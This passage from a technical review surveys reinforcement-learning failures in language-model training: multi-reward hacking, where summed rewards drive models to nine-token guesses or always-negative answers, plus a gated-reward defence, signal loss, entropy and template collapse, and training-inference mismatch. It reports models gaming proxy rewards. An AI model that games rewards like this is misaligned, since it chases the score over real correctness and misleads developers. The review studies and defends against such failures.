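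Li, Woo and colleagues tested combined rewards more systematically in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They call the problem aggregation-induced drift in their title but formally define it as multi-reward hacking. It occurs if, for every policy that earns the highest possible combined reward, some other policy has a lower combined reward and a higher true reward. This is the kind of reversal in Skalse and colleagues' definition, but it must happen at the optimum. The problem lies in how the rewards are combined, so each one may still be a reasonable measure of something the developer wants.

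Their mathematical model has a main reward, such as correctness, and an easier one, such as brevity. Suppose a policy can either take a shortcut or try to solve the problem. The shortcut always earns the easy reward and is correct by luck 10% of the time. A serious attempt earns both rewards 10% of the time, correctness alone 81% of the time and nothing otherwise. If each reward is worth 1, the shortcut earns 1.10 on average and the serious attempt earns 1.01, even though the serious attempt is correct 91% of the time.

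Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates then drive the probability of the shortcut to 1 from any starting policy. The proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning either one alone, as long as serious attempts sometimes fail and the two rewards don't always come together. In a calculation that started with 45% serious attempts and 5% shortcuts, serious attempts first became more common, but shortcuts reached 99% after 10,235 updates. Without dividing by the standard deviation, this took 22,445 updates. Dropping the division cannot prevent this outcome because the sum itself favours the shortcut.

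Giving the easy reward a smaller weight changes the sum and makes the division matter much more. Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight for the easy reward, as a fraction of the correctness weight, for cases where no response can earn both rewards.

| Success rate of serious attempts | Without the division | GRPO, starting with 85% serious attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% shortcuts |
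|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.21 | None found |

On easy problems, GRPO tolerates a larger bonus weight than the plain average does before it favours the shortcut. On hard problems, many groups contain no correct answer, and dividing by the group's standard deviation restores even a tiny bonus to full size. In the last cell, GRPO favoured the shortcut at every weight tested, down to a thousandth of the weight on correctness. Training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a weight that looks safe on average may still reward the shortcut on the hard ones.

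### Short answers and negative answers

Li and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics with two rewards at a time. The second reward went either to responses below a length limit, which some correct responses can meet, or to negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems in the Qwen runs. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems. Li and colleagues propose the gated rule as a defence.

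| Model and second reward | Before training | Correctness only | Equal sum | Gated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, short | 6.8% | 31.0% | 11.9% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, short | 4.9% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative | 6.8% | 31.0% | 2.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, negative | 4.8% | 50.3% | 3.4% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, negative | 49.9% | 76.7% | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, negative | 55.1% | 76.6% | 6.1% | 78.5% |

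With the equal sum, the two Qwen models learned to guess in responses of about nine tokens, or to give negative answers almost every time. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with the reward for negative answers, kept pace with the correctness-only run for most of training and then fell to 4.4%.

The same thing happened in programming, where the second reward was for fast programs. When programs had to finish within 3 milliseconds, which no correct solution could do, the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in four attempts fell from 45.9% to 10.8%.

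Several standard remedies also failed. Training with separate normalisation collapsed in both mathematics settings. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 did not stop the shortcut, and with β = 1 the model hardly learned. Another method lowered the bonus weight once at least half the responses earned the bonus. The weight reached zero within about 20 steps, but the model still finished with short guesses or negative answers, even though it was then training on correctness alone. Removing the bonus did not undo the damage, perhaps because a policy that rarely writes out a solution has few good solutions to reinforce.

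### Choosing which reward comes first

Li and colleagues' defence, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives one reward priority and pays the other only when a response has earned the first. With correctness C and a second reward B, both 0 or 1, the combined reward is

R = C(1 + λB) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct one scores 0.5, and a correct one that also gets the second reward scores 1. The partial reward matters, because a stricter rule that rewarded only short, correct answers still led to nine-token guesses, probably because long, correct solutions got nothing.

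They prove that the gated rule favours serious attempts from any starting policy, for any positive λ, if such attempts sometimes succeed. In the experiments, it shortened responses by 33% to 44% in the two Qwen models. But about 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were short wrong answers, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone. The proof treats each problem separately, whereas a real model that learns to be brief on easy problems may also be brief on hard ones.

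Li and colleagues choose which reward comes first by training a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and picking the one that changes the model least, measured by KL divergence per token. Shortcuts tend to be responses that the original model almost never wrote, so learning one produces a large divergence. Correctness had the lowest divergence every time, by a factor of 2.8 to 23. However, a reward that the model never earns would produce no updates and no divergence, so the test would select it too. A developer who already knows that correctness comes first can skip the test and use the gate alone.

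### Reward hacking, correctness collapse, or both

The equal-sum runs that rewarded negative answers showed both proxy optimisation and training collapse. The final Qwen3-1.7B policy averaged a combined reward of 0.51, compared with 0.17 for the policy trained on correctness alone, but it was far less accurate than the starting model. The Llama runs are the clearest cases because those models could already solve about half the problems.

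The runs that rewarded short answers were reward hacking, but whether they count as a collapse depends on the baseline. Their final accuracy was well below that of correctness-only training but above the starting level, which was probably low because the software cut responses off at 512 tokens and the untrained models averaged nearly that many. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking compares a policy with its starting point, so it would not include these runs.

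Verma's five-component run seems to have gone through two stages. Between steps 500 and 1,000 the score rose while accuracy fell, which looks like reward hacking, subject to the doubts about sample size. At step 1,302 the training score and accuracy both collapsed, making this stage a correctness collapse, possibly with an optimisation breakdown. The F1-only run also collapsed, but Verma attributes this to a loss of training signal, which does not involve hacking.

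In another run, Li and colleagues weighted correctness at 0.9 and negative answers at 0.1. Qwen3-1.7B still ended with 99.9% negative answers and 2.7% accuracy. Its combined reward was 0.12, above the starting model's 0.06 but less than half the 0.28 that the correctness-only policy would have earned. The result fits the broad description of reward hacking, since reward rose and accuracy fell, but not Li and colleagues' own definition, because the final policy was far from the best one for the combined reward.

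The surrogate objective, which gave the small bonus full weight whenever a whole group was wrong, is the more likely cause of that collapse. The collapse in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* may have had the same cause, because a small saving in length penalties cannot make up for losing most of the correct answers. Li and colleagues tried removing the division only with equal weights, where the sum itself favours the shortcut. Repeating that test with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would show whether the division was responsible.

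## Correct rewards that run out of signal or variety

Training can also stall or go wrong when the verifier scores answers correctly. Competition mathematics comes close to perfect scoring because most problems have a single final answer that a program can compare with a key. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reduced scoring errors further by rewriting about 17,000 problems so that every answer is an integer. If a run on such problems stops improving, a faulty reward is an unlikely cause.

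### When every response scores the same

As a policy improves, more of its groups have equal rewards and provide no learning signal. The probability of equal rewards is p^G + (1 − p)^G, as given earlier. For groups of eight, this is 43% if the policy solves the question with 90% probability. It rises to 92% at 99%, where only about one group in 13 contributes to the update.

Without a KL penalty, a uniform group does no direct harm, but it leaves fewer groups to average over. If 69% of the groups in a batch of 512 are uniform, only the other 159 contribute to the update, so its noise-to-signal ratio is about 1.8 times what it would be if all 512 contributed.

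In the baseline run of Tan and colleagues, which rewarded only correct final answers, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training. Accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. They attribute both the plateau and the decline to the loss of signal, which they call signal exhaustion. Signal loss could explain the plateau, but a zero gradient cannot lower accuracy. The decline needs another cause, such as noisier updates from the remaining groups or overfitting after several passes through the same problems.

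Another of their comparisons gives reason to doubt that signal loss is the main cause of the plateau. Their rubric-ranking remedy, PAPO, lets the policy learn even from a group of eight correct responses, and it reached 51.3%. A simpler version, which multiplied the correctness reward by the rubric score, peaked at 46.7%. When all eight responses are correct, the simpler version multiplies every rubric score by 1, so the two versions give identical advantages. PAPO's lead must therefore come from groups that mix right and wrong answers, or from chance differences between runs.

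*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (ICML 2026) proposes monitoring signal loss with the Advantage Collapse Rate, the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation of practically zero. The researchers trained six Qwen2.5 models on 500 mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty, using groups of eight responses. Under GRPO, the average rate ranged from 28% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 45% for the smallest, with 0.5 billion.

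They also ran 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size. The rate over the first 100 steps predicted final accuracy on MATH-500 fairly well:

final accuracy (%) = 51.4 − 29.6 × early collapse rate.

The formula predicts a final accuracy of about 45% for a run with an early collapse rate of 20%, and about 34% for one with a rate of 60%. It accounts for 62% of the variance in final accuracy, but it does not show that uniform groups lower accuracy, because small models tend to have more of them and would score lower anyway. When *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* varied only the sampling temperature, the two settings with the lowest collapse rates (5% and 8%) had the lowest accuracies (54% and 56%), while a setting with a rate of 46% reached 63.5%.

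### Replacing uniform groups or adding virtual rewards

Dynamic sampling, one of DAPO's techniques, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. The update always averages over the same number of useful groups, but filling the batch takes more sampling as the policy improves. If the policy solved every question 90% of the time, it would take 1.8 groups of eight, on average, to get one worth keeping, and at 99% it would take 13.

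The DAPO team started from plain GRPO and added techniques one at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Technique added | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores responses that the length limit cut off | 36% |
| Clip-Higher | Lets rare tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalises responses gradually as they near the limit | 41% |
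| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, whatever the response length | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces uniform groups | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, though its contribution might have been different if the team had added it first. The final system beat the 47% that DeepSeek had reached with the same base model, using half as many training steps. Step counts can understate how much sampling the method needs, because each step can require many more responses. *DAPO* argues that a few very long responses usually determine how long sampling takes, so the extra responses need not slow training much.

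Dropping the uniform groups without replacing them takes less compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that this raised the accuracy their runs were approaching, compared with leaving the groups in the average. Permanently removing each question once the policy had solved it at least 90% of the time raised that accuracy further.

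Virtual samples instead produce a gradient from groups whose responses all receive the same reward. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* adds invented, or virtual, rewards when it computes a group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses are correct and one virtual reward of 0.5 is added. The mean becomes 0.944 and the standard deviation 0.157, so every response gets an advantage of +0.35. If all eight are wrong and the virtual reward is 0.1, every response gets −0.35.

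These advantages don't compare responses with each other. They make each response more probable if it passed and less probable if it failed. This can be useful with an accurate verifier, but with a faulty one it would keep reinforcing an exploit even after every response in the group used it, at which point ordinary GRPO would stop.

The method lowered the collapse rate to between 11% and 18% and raised average accuracy by about 4 to 6 points over GRPO. Part of the drop may be automatic, since a virtual reward gives a uniform group a non-zero standard deviation. The GRPO baseline may also have been weak, since the 14-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 89.2% before training to 71.8% after GRPO.

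### How correct rewards reduce variety

Entropy collapse can occur with accurate rewards too. In the DAPO team's first runs, entropy dropped quickly and some groups contained nearly identical responses.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, traced the fall to which tokens the updates favour. Let π(v) be the probability of token v at some point in a response, and Δz(v) the change that an update makes to its score before the scores become probabilities. For a small update, the change in entropy at that point is approximately

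−Cov(log π(v), Δz(v)),

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. Entropy falls if the update mainly raises the scores of tokens that are already likely.

Suppose a policy chooses among three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.90. Multiplying the first answer's weight by exp(0.5) and rescaling gives 0.71, 0.22 and 0.07, and entropy falls to 0.76. Applying the same factor to the third answer instead gives 0.56, 0.28 and 0.15, and entropy rises to 0.97. The covariance formula predicts changes of −0.12 and +0.07, close to the actual −0.14 and +0.07. A small increase in one answer's score lowers entropy if that answer's probability is above e^(−entropy), here 0.41, and raises entropy if it is below.

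Penalties affect entropy in the opposite way to rewards. Penalising a likely wrong answer raises entropy, while penalising an unlikely one lowers it. Accurate rewards can therefore increase variety when the policy is confidently wrong. But a pretrained model's most probable next steps are often good ones, so training mostly reinforces what the model already favours. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between an action's probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training.

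### Does higher accuracy require lower entropy?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve linking the two quantities. If R is the score on held-out problems and H is the entropy, then

R = −a·e^H + b,

with a and b fitted to each model. When H reaches zero, the score can rise no further than b − a. The experiments covered 11 models from four families, without a KL penalty. According to a summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the eventual gain came in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

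The fit is useful for forecasting, but it does not show that entropy must fall for accuracy to rise. In an ordinary run, accuracy rises quickly and entropy falls quickly before both level off, so a smooth curve could relate them even if neither caused the other.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model must trade entropy for accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems with an entropy bonus that applied only when entropy fell below its starting level. The bonus grew while entropy was below that level and shrank once it recovered. After an early dip, entropy fluctuated around the starting level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus.

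Higher entropy also did not reliably go with higher accuracy. Jin and colleagues found rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy that ranged from −0.89 on programming problems to +0.63 on instruction following. On AIME, the correlation was +0.42 for the 2024 problems and +0.05 for the 2025 problems.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training objectives on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH-500 problems. The objectives that preserved more entropy did not consistently score higher. The covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 95.5% of the intervals they checked, excluding failed runs. Cui and colleagues' explanation of entropy changes therefore has stronger support than their claim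 about how those changes hurt performance.

The same study offers one reason why falling entropy can be harmless. In all 12 final models, average next-token entropy was higher in wrong responses than in correct ones. If it is 0.6 in wrong responses and 0.3 in correct ones, then raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.48 to 0.36, even if the correct responses stay just as varied. But Yu and colleagues also found some real narrowing. Every trained model for which they could report the measure used a narrower range of valid solution strategies than its starting model.

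### Fixes that hold entropy up, and one that failed

With Clip-Higher, the DAPO team raised the limit on how much a token's probability can increase in one round from the usual 20% to 28%. Over ten rounds, a token's probability could then rise from 0.01 to at most 0.118, instead of 0.062. The team left the limit on decreases at 20%, because loosening it could push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it.

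Cui and colleagues' two remedies act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a small share of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov keeps them but penalises changes in their probabilities. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, as reported in *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the training library verl.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
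|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Verma tried several of these remedies in five successive versions of the search agent run. These runs are a less clean test than the mathematics runs because the agent's reward could include more than correctness.

In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The responses in each group became alike, their rewards converged and learning stalled. Verma concludes that entropy collapse and signal loss are the same failure measured in two ways. In this run the entropy collapse probably led to the signal loss, but each can also occur alone.

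The second and third versions added a fixed bonus for entropy. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus was small, but a large bonus made entropy explode and the agent produced incoherent text. Verma argues that no fixed bonus can work throughout a run, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus avoids this problem by changing its strength.

The fourth version used Clip-Higher alone, which delayed the collapse for a few hundred steps. The fifth version added Clip-Cov, which excluded about one token in 5,000 from the update. Entropy oscillated less and less, reached about 0.73, and drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one question set and 5.6 on another. If each set had 36 questions, as in many of the project's early evaluations, those gains would amount to three questions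 on the first set and two on the second.

Training can still collapse with Clip-Cov. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 60.8% of MATH-500 problems at step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around this time, the responses within most groups received equal rewards, so the updates had almost no signal that could correct the policy.

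This was a correctness collapse under a rule-based check of the final answer, with no sign of reward hacking. The reward depended on the boxed answer, so it must have fallen with accuracy, and an engineer could have seen the failure on the reward curve. Signal loss explains why the model did not recover, but not why its responses began to grow. Yu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the result doesn't show whether Clip-Cov caused the failure or how often it would recur.

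### Varied reasoning that ignores the question

A policy can keep its entropy and still stop responding to its input. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that reason and act over several turns, and found that some developed stock reasoning that varied between attempts but hardly depended on the input. The paper calls this template collapse. It resembles the majority-vote policy that answered 1 to everything, except that here the reward came from the task.

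Let X be the input and Z the reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

Entropy monitors track H(Z | X), the variety among responses to the same input. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it.

Suppose there are four equally common questions, and the policy chooses evenly between two lines of reasoning specific to each. H(Z | X) is then log 2, or 0.69, and the mutual information is log 4, or 1.39, because the reasoning always identifies the question. If the policy instead chooses evenly between the same two stock arguments for all four questions, the mutual information falls to zero, but H(Z | X) is still 0.69, so an entropy monitor would show no change.

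To estimate the mutual information, the researchers calculate the probability the policy assigns to each piece of reasoning after every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, it should be most probable after its own prompt. Under complete template collapse, this test would pick the right prompt only by chance, which is 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. Their best version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. That correlation is moderate, and it does not show whether the templates or the poor performance came first.

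Wang and colleagues argue that the task gradient shrinks as the rewards within a group become more alike, while the gradients from a KL penalty and an entropy bonus do not. When they sorted prompts by reward variance, the task gradient grew with the variance, but the combined gradient from the penalty and bonus stayed flat. The penalty and bonus therefore dominate the update on prompts with little variance. Because they act the same way on every prompt, they can reduce the differences between responses to different inputs. An entropy bonus could also hide the problem by keeping H(Z | X) high.

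The proposed remedy ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. Unlike dynamic sampling, this can also drop groups whose rewards differ only slightly. It improved both input dependence and performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming. These experiments support the explanation better than the correlation does, because they test the effect of changing the training. But filtering also removes noisy updates, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to templates.

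### Long runs that kept improving

Several much longer runs avoided collapse. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks to see whether prolonged training would extend what it could solve. Khatri and colleagues later went further with a recipe called ScaleRL, using an 8-billion-parameter model and Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

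| Run | Steps | Computation | Main stabilisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | About 2,000 | 16,000 GPU-hours | KL penalty, resets of the reference model, entropy controls |
| ScaleRL, 8B | 7,400 | 100,000 GPU-hours | Limited probability ratios, more precise final layer, removal of uniform groups and easy questions |
| ScaleRL, Scout | 7,100 | 50,000 GPU-hours | The same recipe |

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems:

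R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C the computation used so far, A the level the run approaches, C_mid the computation at which it has made half its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, a run makes 80% of that gain by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid. A healthy run should therefore show a long plateau near its limit. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

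The limit A also depended on the training method. In an early comparison on the same model, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Cui and colleagues had found that their fitted ceiling did not depend on which of three algorithms they used, which suggested that it was determined by the model and the data. Khatri and colleagues' result shows that at least some apparent ceilings come from correctable faults in the training software.

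When the ScaleRL team removed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, most versions approached a similar pass rate, though more slowly, so no single stabiliser explains the recipe's success. ScaleRL had no KL penalty, but *Scaling Up RL* (2025), another report on prolonged training, found a KL penalty more effective against entropy collapse than Clip-Higher and temperature adjustments. As the policy moved away from its reference model, the penalty began to dominate the updates, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser's running averages.

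ProRL's gains also shrank after thousands of steps, and its performance stagnated or began to decline, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*. The follow-up method, BroRL, samples more responses per prompt. NVIDIA reports that this raised the share of prompts that passed the dynamic-sampling filter from 41% to 62%. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare failure or success. For a question that the policy solves 99% of the time, 8% of groups of eight have mixed rewards, compared with 47% of groups of 64.

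*ARMOR* (2026) examines why a KL penalty may fail to stop such late declines, even when the reference is the best model found so far. The usual penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so it is barely affected when the policy stops writing some good responses. Suppose the reference model uses three valid methods with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy shifts to 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. The usual KL divergence is 0.50, and it can't exceed 0.51 even if the other two methods disappear completely. The divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's responses, is 1.87 and has no upper limit. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.01, abandoning both methods would reduce the policy's reward by only about 0.005.

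### Is entropy loss a case of Goodhart's law?

If a developer wants only correct answers and the verifier recognises them, entropy loss by itself is not a Goodhart effect. A policy that always writes the same correct solution earns the maximum reward and does what the developer wants. If the policy narrows too early and never finds a better method, its reward stays lower than it could have been. This is a failure to optimise the reward rather than reward hacking, which requires the reward to rise.

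Training on a correct reward can still make a policy worse for a developer who also wants variety. Suppose a policy solves every question half the time. Its accuracy on a single attempt is 50%, and the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 99.6%. After training, the policy always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. Single-attempt accuracy has risen to 60%, but the chance of success within eight attempts has fallen to 60%. For a developer who will sample several answers and check them, this is the kind of reversal that Skalse and colleagues define, even though the verifier made no mistakes.

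Jin and colleagues' results suggest that this happens to some degree in practice. On all five mathematics benchmarks, entropy correlated positively with the chance of success within 64 attempts (0.13 to 0.59). Making more updates from each batch raised the training reward, but it added less than one point to average accuracy on mathematics tests and lowered the chance of success within 64 attempts. Training also made the model more confident in both right and wrong responses, and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. A reward for correct answers does not penalise misplaced confidence, so a developer who wants reliable confidence would have to measure it separately.

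Verma's large entropy bonus fits Goodhart's law more directly. The bonus was meant to encourage useful exploration, but it rewarded any spread in the next-token probabilities, so the agent could get it by writing noise.

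## A correct verifier and a distorted objective in a 30-billion-parameter model

Training can also collapse when the verifier is correct and scores still vary within groups, if the software turns those scores into the wrong updates. Dong, Fu and colleagues (*Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, 2026) studied this problem in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems with known answers. They argue that small, systematic errors in how much each token counts add a hidden goal to the objective, and that training optimises this goal much as it would a flawed reward. They call this objective-level hacking.

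### Why two programs disagree about the same model

In *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues trace the training-inference mismatch to the use of separate programs for generating responses and updating the model. Both programs load the same parameters but do the arithmetic differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities.

Rounding is one reason, because the common number format bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits. 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different results.

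Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which makes the problem worse. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores, so only about 3 billion parameters are active for any one token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can lead the two programs to pick different experts, which changes the input to every later layer. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so rounding differences cannot change which parameters it uses.

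*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two programs' raw outputs. In a dense model the differences were small and bounded, as rounding would produce. In a mixture-of-experts model most differences were also small, but a few were very large, and the largest grew as the programs selected different experts in more layers.

They also show why improbable tokens suffer most. Let p be the probability that the training software gives a token, q the probability from the generation software, and m = p/q the mismatch ratio. If ε is the difference between the two log-odds, then

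m = p + (1 − p)e^ε.

Suppose the training software gives a token twice the odds that the generation software does. If p is 0.99, m is 1.01, which is close to agreement, but if p is 0.1, m is 1.9.

### The extra term in the objective

GRPO's formula assumes that the responses come from the policy as the training software computes it. They actually come from the generation software. Let X be a token's contribution to the objective, meaning its advantage times the ratio of its current to its older probability, divided by the group size and the response length. Drawing tokens with probability q has the same effect as drawing them with probability p and weighting each by q/p:

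E_q[X] ≈ E_p[X · q/p].

The weight q/p averages 1 under p, because the sum of p × q/p over all tokens is the sum of q. The actual objective therefore differs from the intended one by

ΔJ ≈ Σ E_p[X(q/p − 1)] = Σ Cov_p(X, q/p),

summed over tokens. The extra term is zero if the disagreement between the programs has nothing to do with how much a token contributes.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point. The training software gives each a probability of 0.5, while the generation software gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If their contributions are +1 and −1, the intended objective is 0 and the actual one is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The covariance is also 0.2.

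The result is approximate, partly because q/p corrects the probability of each token but not the probability of the text before it. The uncorrected error can be large in long responses. If m has a standard deviation of 0.014 and the errors on different tokens are independent, the two programs' probabilities for a whole response of 8,000 tokens will typically differ by a factor of about 3.5.

The derivation shows that the update is biased, but not that the bias makes the mismatch grow. Dong and colleagues suggest that the extra term encourages the model to write tokens with a high q/p in good responses and avoid them in bad ones. However, q/p is a fixed number within an update, so no gradient flows through it and nothing directly rewards making it larger. The extra weight only pushes some tokens harder than others. Experiments are needed to determine whether this widens the gap between the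 programs.

### Changing the weights on purpose

In each training step, Dong and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 128 problems from the DAPO collection and then made four updates. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, and they measured mismatch as the standard deviation of m over all the tokens in a step.

| Training method | What happened to the mismatch |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 20% clipping limits | Grew |
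| The same, with truncated importance sampling | Grew more slowly |
| GRPO, upper limit loosened to 24% or 28% | Grew more slowly as the limit loosened |
| GSPO, which clips whole responses | No abnormal growth |
| GSPO, improbable tokens weighted by 1.2, 2 or 3 | Grew, and faster with larger weights |
| GSPO, improbable tokens ignored | Grew |
| GSPO, random weights averaging 1 | No abnormal growth |

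Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies each token's contribution by m, up to a fixed cap. Without the cap, this would cancel the bias in the choice of each token, since q × p/q = p. The cap stops a few very large ratios from dominating the update. TIS changes neither program, so the slower growth of the mismatch suggests that the biased objective was contributing to it. TIS also improved validation accuracy and slowed the fall in entropy.

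The clipping result is more surprising, because clipping is usually meant to stabilise training. But clipping also reweights tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach an upper limit of 20%, because a 20% increase would take its probability above 1. The upper limit therefore affects only less probable tokens. At step 400 the tightest setting clipped 0.35% of tokens and the loosest 0.13%. A looser upper limit also tends to keep entropy higher, as described earlier, so the settings differ in more than how they weight tokens.

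Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces each response's token ratios with their geometric mean and clips the response as a unit. At the three steps reported, its clipped share was between 8.5% and 15.3%, dozens of times GRPO's share, without abnormal growth in the mismatch. The amount of clipping therefore cannot explain the growth. But GSPO also changes the ratio that multiplies the advantage, so switching to it doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

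The strongest evidence comes from distorting GSPO, which had been stable. Dong and colleagues changed only the weight of tokens with a probability below 0.1. A 20% increase was enough to make the mismatch grow. Accuracy also fell in these runs and did not recover. Ignoring improbable tokens made the mismatch grow too, so the cause was not simply too much weight on them.

Random token weights, drawn independently of everything else from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, had no such effect. Dong and colleagues conclude that bias, not variance, drives the growth. The comparison supports this for noise of that kind, which largely cancels over the millions of tokens in a step, but real mismatch includes rare, extreme ratios that may not cancel so well. Li and Liu (2025) argue that mismatch can do harm through both bias, which pushes the optimiser towards the wrong solution,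 and variance, which can stall it.

### The feedback loop and the failed restarts

Once a run began to collapse, going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training batches did not prevent another collapse. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which mismatch distorts the token weights, the distorted weights bias the objective, and training on the biased objective increases the mismatch.

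Their measurements show how the feedback loop might sustain itself. Mismatch is largest on improbable tokens, and the average of m on those tokens fell further below 1 as training went on. The researchers attribute this to survival bias. A token enters the training data only if the generation software samples it, so tokens to which it happens to assign too high a probability are more likely to appear, and this bias grows with the mismatch.

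They support the idea with a proof that q/p averages at least 1 over generated tokens. In the two-token example, it averages 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. But the proof covers all tokens together and doesn't establish anything specific about improbable ones. Over all generated tokens, m averages exactly 1, so the evidence that it declines on improbable tokens comes from the measurements.

The failed restarts are also weaker evidence for a loop than they may seem. They make a single bad batch an unlikely cause, but if the training method causes the collapse, restarting with the same method will cause it again, whether or not the mismatch reinforces itself. A more informative test would restart two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the old objective and one with a corrected one.

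Mismatch became abnormal before entropy or the size of the gradient, which makes it a useful early warning, though it may still be an early symptom rather than a cause. Entropy is harder to interpret because it fell in the GRPO runs and rose when the researchers overweighted improbable tokens.

### Which links have experiments behind them

The experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B changed some links in the loop directly and only observed others.

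| Link | Evidence from Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Systematic reweighting increases mismatch | Direct intervention at several strengths |
| Mismatch biases the objective | Derivation, supported by the effect of TIS |
| Mismatch lowers accuracy | The two changed together |
| Greater mismatch causes further growth | Pattern over time |

These experiments do not establish whether the mismatch lowers accuracy, because reweighting tokens could lower accuracy directly and raise the mismatch as a side effect. Separating these explanations requires changing the mismatch while keeping the objective fixed.

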